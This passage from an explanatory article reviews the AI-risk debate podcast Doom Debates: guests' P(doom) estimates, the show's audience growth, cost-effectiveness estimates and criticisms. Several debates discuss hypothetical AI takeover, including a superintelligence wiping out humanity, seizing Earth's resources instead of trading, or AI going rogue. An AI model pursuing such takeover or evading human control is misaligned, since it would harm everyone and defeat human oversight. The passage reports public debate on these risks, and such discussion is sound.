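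Shapira concluded that their policies followed from their P(doom) and that they would propose similar laws if they both put it at 25% or 40%. He is probably partly right, but Ball had also argued that a licensing system could make AI less safe, and he could still make that objection with a higher P(doom).

### Would superintelligence spare us?

Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist and fitness entrepreneur, first debated Shapira in May 2025, in what became the show's most popular episode. The episode notes for *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* (Shapira, 2025) list its central question as whether an AI would keep humans around to study them. Israetel thought it would, because even a selfish AI bent on conquering the galaxy would want to understand the most complex thing in the solar system. Shapira thought it would more likely turn Earth into a factory running at 300 degrees Celsius, and the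 two agreed to disagree.

Israetel returned a year later in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026). When asked for his P(doom), he answered, "Bunch of zeros repeating", with a one somewhere after them. This time Shapira divided the Doom Train into two questions, whether AI could kill everyone and whether it would.

Shapira and Israetel barely disagreed about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Israetel thought it might be able to by the early or middle 2030s, using an engineered virus or tiny drones. He said it would hold off because it would still need people to mine its metals and run its factories. He granted that by 2040 it would have godlike power and that nobody could stop it if it wanted to kill us.

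Shapira and Israetel spent much of their debate on whether a superintelligence would want to wipe out humanity. Israetel said that today's chatbots are already kinder than almost any human. He argued that companies give them good values, and that a superintelligence able to rewrite itself would improve on those values. He thought it absurd that something so intelligent would stay obsessed with making paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal. Shapira agreed that he might trust Claude's moral judgment over the average person's. But he expected the AI that ends up running companies and armies to have a ruthless streak as well, like a program that finds winning moves in a game regardless of whether they are right. Israetel kept asking what would make it lose its good values. Shapira admitted that he hadn't yet made a convincing case, and later that his picture of how things go wrong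 was "a little bit fuzzy".

Shapira did better when Israetel turned to economics. Israetel said AI would trade with humans because of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others. Shapira pointed out that the principle compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other side's land and building your own factory. Israetel objected that conquest uses resources too, but he conceded that by 2040 humans would have very little to offer. Shapira thought clearing humans off the planet might take 0.1% of an AI's resources, a small amount compared with gaining the whole Earth.

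Israetel explained his tiny P(doom) by the number of steps he rejects in the argument for doom. If he has a 1% chance of being wrong about each, rejecting three steps brings the risk down to one in a million. Like Hanson's calculation, which used larger numbers, this one assumes that the errors are independent. But if Israetel is wrong about how a superintelligence would think, he is probably wrong about several steps at once.

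His hopes for the future also weaken his argument about curiosity. He imagined most people moving into the cloud, after which the AI might crush the Earth to make computer chips while keeping a record of everything that had lived there. If an AI can keep the information without the planet, its curiosity doesn't protect anyone who stays behind.

Shapira and Israetel parted on good terms. Israetel said that if humanity survives, it will be largely because people like Shapira raised the alarm.

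### Job losses and smaller disasters

Moshe Vardi, a much-honored computer scientist at Rice University, came on in March 2026. He expects AI to put people out of work but not to kill them, so he says "we're screwed" but not doomed. According to the chapter list on Shapira's page, the episode also covers what would happen to people's sense of purpose, and whether a mad scientist or a data center full of geniuses could destroy humanity.

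Vardi had nonetheless signed the 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Shapira asked him why. Someone can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to guard against it, so signing didn't contradict his view. Shapira's slower route to doom begins with the job losses Vardi expects, but they disagree about whether people can stay safe once they are no longer needed.

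The economist Noah Smith moved towards Shapira's view. His P(doom) rose tenfold between his first appearance and his return on 17 March 2026, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, partly because of the rise of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. He thinks the most likely disaster would be much worse than COVID-19, but he expects society to respond after some "growing pains". He also argued that incidents of AI going rogue should *lower* P(doom), presumably because they alert people before the danger is too great. Robins gave a similar reason that August for expecting people to stop a rogue AI in time. Smith and Shapira's conversation got heated, but by the end they were looking for policies they could both support.

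### The $10,000 debate

In May 2026, Shapira used his older, personal YouTube channel to host a debate between Yudkowsky and an anonymous challenger. The challenger had put $10,000 in escrow, which Yudkowsky would receive if he turned up. According to *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (Shapira, 2026), Yudkowsky didn't need the money but wanted a way for people to prove they were serious about debating him, and he thought $10,000 was a good threshold.

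The challenger planned to keep his camera off. He had spent weeks mocking Yudkowsky on Twitter and predicted that Shapira would refuse to publish the recording. He had also donated $100 to Doom Debates, with the comment "Cause I dumb". On 1 May, Shapira was still guessing who the challenger was. Shapira announced the finished debate on 5 May, and Doom Debates billed the challenger as a "Secret AI Lab Director".

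## How has the show been received, and has it changed minds?

Doom Debates has a small, devoted audience that grew quickly for a year and then seems to have levelled off. All the figures come from Shapira, who has switched between measures, so the exact trend is unclear.

| Date | YouTube audience |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 640 subscribers; about 1,400 views an episode |
| Mid-2025 | About 5,000 views an episode; 30,000 hours watched a month |
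| Late 2025 | 40,000 views a month |
| February 2026 | About 2,000 hours watched per video, at one or two videos a week |
| Mid-2026 to September 2026 | Over 20,000 hours watched a month |

Two months after the launch, Shapira wrote on Doom Debates' Manifund page that he was aiming for 10,000 subscribers by the end of 2024. He thought one or two hit episodes, such as a thorough takedown of Andreessen, would be enough to get there. His later updates on the page give view counts but don't mention the target. When he set the target, the average viewer watched thirteen and a half minutes, about 15% of an episode. But each video drew around 80 comments, roughly as many as most videos by Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer with 218,000 subscribers. Shapira took this as a sign of unusual enthusiasm.

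Shapira also said the project would not have gone as he hoped if viewing grew by less than half in a year and the channel still had fewer than 250,000 subscribers. In mid-2025 that looked unlikely. He told Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber, hosts of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, that people were watching 30,000 hours a month and that the figure was doubling about every three months. He said four more doublings would make the show well known. At that rate, it would have reached 480,000 hours a month by mid-2026. In his summer 2025 donation appeal, Shapira gave the monthly figure as "over 20,000" hours, plus more than 10,000 podcast downloads.

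The show seems to have failed his test on watch time. The comparison may be a little harsh, because the 30,000 figure came soon after the first Israetel debate, the most popular episode. 20,000 hours is still about seven times the monthly average for the first two months.

In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) said the show was at about 1% of where it needed to be, but that this might mean he was halfway there because audiences grow exponentially. That reasoning holds only while the audience keeps doubling. In his appeal a few months later, he still predicted growth of 10 to 100 times within three years, because he expects the public to become much more interested in AI extinction.

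The audience is 96% male, and about 80% is in the United States, Britain and Canada. Shapira was unhappy with the gender imbalance, which he attributed to the rationalist and doomer communities having started out very male. He hoped that more famous guests would bring in more women. When one of the video makers at the talk suggested inviting more women as guests, he agreed, but said that the few women in the field get a lot of requests.

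### Praise and an outside estimate

Much of the published praise for the show appears on its donation page, where Shapira selected it to encourage donations. He quotes Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's *War Room*, among others. One admirer generally dislikes debates but thought the guests made the format work in the debate between Tegmark and Ball. The most persuasive compliment comes from a man whose podcast appearance Shapira had criticised point by point. The man recommended Shapira's video to others, including the parts where he himself came off badly.

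The comments on the Manifund page are mostly from donors. One wrote that he often can't follow Yudkowsky, but that Shapira makes the same ideas clear. Shapira says he gets little abuse, perhaps two rude comments on a video for every fifty kind ones.

A more detached assessment came in September 2025 from Austin Chen of Manifund and Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants there. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much useful viewing each channel produced per dollar. They calculated "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" and divided the result by the channel's costs:

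Views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The last three factors are matters of judgment. For audience, an average person counts as 1, and viewers with more influence or relevant talent count for more. Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute by Robert Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos. The message factor runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the scorer wants that message to spread.

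*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, an estimate posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranked Doom Debates third from bottom. A commenter recalculated the ranking in three other ways, and Doom Debates came last of ten channels each time. It got about one view per dollar, compared with 36 for AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Abramovitch counted unpaid work as a cost, at the salary the person could earn elsewhere, and said this hurt Doom Debates "quite severely". Long podcasts in general also did worse than videos of five to thirty minutes. The show's message doesn't seem to have been the problem, since he gave it 0.4 for fidelity, close to the 0.5 he gave The Cognitive Revolution, one of the most cost-effective channels.

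Counting Shapira's time as a cost is reasonable, since he could spend it on something else, but donors don't pay for it. At 20,000 hours of viewing a month and $150,000 a year, the show delivers roughly 96 minutes of viewing per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. Abramovitch calculated that a dollar spent on promoting videos through YouTube buys about eight minutes. So the show can rank poorly among AI safety channels and still be a much cheaper way to get attention than advertising.

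Shapira objected that the method penalizes young projects. He said it would have given Nvidia or the podcaster Lex Fridman a low score in their first year, when they had incurred costs but not yet seen the benefits. The commenter who had ranked him last agreed that most of the show's value lay in the chance that it would take off. Abramovitch had left out future growth because every creator would argue for their own, and his caution looks wise given the show's watch time over the next year. Chen argued in the show's favor that an interview with someone like Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts an influential person's views on record even if few people watch it.

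### Criticisms and replies

The most useful criticism has come from people who share Shapira's worries. When Trazzi objected in 2024 to the show's confrontational framing, he had in mind a debate in which Shapira repeatedly asked Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account, about the "inputs / outputs" of Verdon's startup. Trazzi thought the question was fair, but that Shapira didn't seem to be engaging with Verdon's plan. Shapira called the debate his worst and said every episode of Doom Debates was better.

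Trazzi later watched more episodes, warmed to the reactions and decided to donate. He still disliked how much time Shapira spent on "optimizers" and "paperclips", and wanted to hear how today's language models could become dangerous. Shapira doesn't seem to have answered this on the page. Different examples wouldn't have fully met the objection, because Shapira thinks the danger will come from systems that behave quite differently from today's chatbots.

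Brodski complained of "train fatigue". He thought focusing on a guest's one or two biggest disagreements would make a better episode than going through every stop on the Doom Train again. Shapira said this was a good point, and by his second debate with Israetel he had cut the train to two questions.

Brodski's main worry was that the show might make people miserable without making them safer. He had seen people fall into deep depression after accepting the argument for doom. Shapira asked whether he would give 95% of the world a P(doom) of 95% if he could do it by snapping his fingers. "Honestly, I might not," Brodski said.

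Shapira openly calls his work fearmongering and thinks the world has too little fear. He compared fear to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps the body fight an infection. Fear would help by making the public demand regulation of AI companies. He accused Brodski of "recoil exaggeration", or worrying more about the kick of a gun than about what the bullet does. He also suspected that the people Brodski had seen were unusual, because a community that preaches doom will first attract people who are drawn to doom. He thought a wider audience would cope better, as most people did with the threat of nuclear war. Brodski conceded that this might be right, though neither of them had any data.

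Zuber found a weakness in the gun analogy. Recoil is worth putting up with if you have something to shoot at, but most people can't do alignment research and would just have to live with the fear. Shapira would accept a fifth of the population struggling if the rest took the problem seriously. His defense therefore depends on frightened viewers having something useful to do.

Opponents have made a harsher charge against the movement as a whole, that it encourages violence. After a Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Shapira debated two people who thought Yudkowsky's words did so. The first was Steven Balik, a short seller and data engineer, according to the episode notes on Apple Podcasts. The second was John Alioto, an AI engineer who had worked at Microsoft and Google. His episode, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), was released on 18 April.

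Both debates focused on Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, which proposed a halt to AI backed by airstrikes, a proposal Shapira supports. Alioto argued that the proposal was violent rhetoric and had helped create the conditions for the attack. Shapira replied that neither he nor the movement's leaders call for lawless violence, and that any proposal for governing something relies on force as a last resort.

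In the transcript Shapira published, Alioto tells him he is "restating his position incorrectly". Judging by the chapter titles, one of Alioto's complaints was that Yudkowsky made no exception for countries that hadn't signed the treaty. Alioto had a point, because the article does allow for force against a country outside the agreement, and a country can't violate a treaty it never joined. Shapira was more convincing about the attack itself, because asking governments to enforce a ban doesn't give anyone permission to firebomb a house. Arguing over the article's wording can't establish whether it influenced the attacker.

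Shapira has also let an ally criticise him on his own show. Holly Elmore of PauseAI came on in 2026 to complain about people she thinks are helping to bring about doom. Shapira's chapter list includes a segment of more than four minutes titled "Beef: Liron Shapira!", which follows her complaints about Dean Ball, Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Guests' minds and viewers' minds

Guests almost never change their minds during a debate. Shapira acknowledged in mid-2025 that the usual change in a guest's P(doom) was zero. He described his "greatest victory" as a guest, apparently Robins, whose estimate rose by five percentage points. Noah Smith's P(doom) increased tenfold between his two appearances, partly because of the rise of AI agents, so it's hard to say how much the first conversation contributed.

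Shapira cares more about persuading the audience than the guest. He told Trazzi in 2024 that he argues as if he were trying to persuade the guest because he wants to show viewers what a good debate looks like. He said he hopes that viewers who hear both sides will move towards his.

Brodski compared the show to debates about atheism. When he argued about religion online in the 2000s, nobody changed their mind in a single conversation, and he took months to lose his own faith. Yet he believed that the public debates of Richard Dawkins, Christopher Hitchens and other famous atheists had gradually made atheism respectable. Shapira liked the comparison and said the world needs people who stay in one place and keep making the same case. This is a reasonable account of how a debate show could work, but religion was also declining for other reasons, and Brodski had no way to isolate the effect of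 the debates.

Shapira could measure his effect more directly. In 2024, Trazzi asked him what he expected viewers to do once convinced, and suggested that he survey them on how much their views had shifted and count how many had joined PauseAI's online chat through the show. Shapira promised to do both. More than two years later, neither his Manifund page nor his donation appeal gives any results.

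He has instead published testimony from supporters. One donor wrote that Shapira had inspired him to get more involved in AI safety advocacy, and another that the show had taught him a lot. These comments show that the podcast matters to some people, but donors are the people most likely to have been moved by it, and some were worried about AI before they found it. Watch time doesn't measure whether viewers changed their minds either. A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate compared counting viewer minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

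Some channels have better evidence of their influence. In the same discussion, Trazzi pointed to Siliconversations, whose video urging viewers to email their political representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. Shapira rarely makes such a direct request. He told the video makers that he sees his show as the "top of the funnel", where people first discover the problem before looking for a next step. He admitted he could do better at suggesting one, but said he didn't know which action would help most. He suggested writing to Congress, joining a protest, talking to friends and, above all, sharing the show. He thought that if it became popular enough, politicians would take it as a sign of what the public wanted.

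Shapira also hopes to influence powerful people directly, but in early 2026 most of his invitations were still unsuccessful. Like Altman, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had not responded.

The guest list has nevertheless improved a great deal since 2024, and now includes Buterin, the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, and Emad Mostaque, who used to run the image-generation company Stability AI. This is probably the clearest sign of progress, but it doesn't show that Shapira can persuade the prominent people he attracts. Mostaque, for example, already put his own P(doom) at 50%.

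In autumn 2026 a reader named Serhat suggested tracking persuasion by ending each debate with both sides saying exactly what evidence would change their minds. Shapira would publish the answers and revisit them later. Shapira called it a good idea and said he would try it on some guests.
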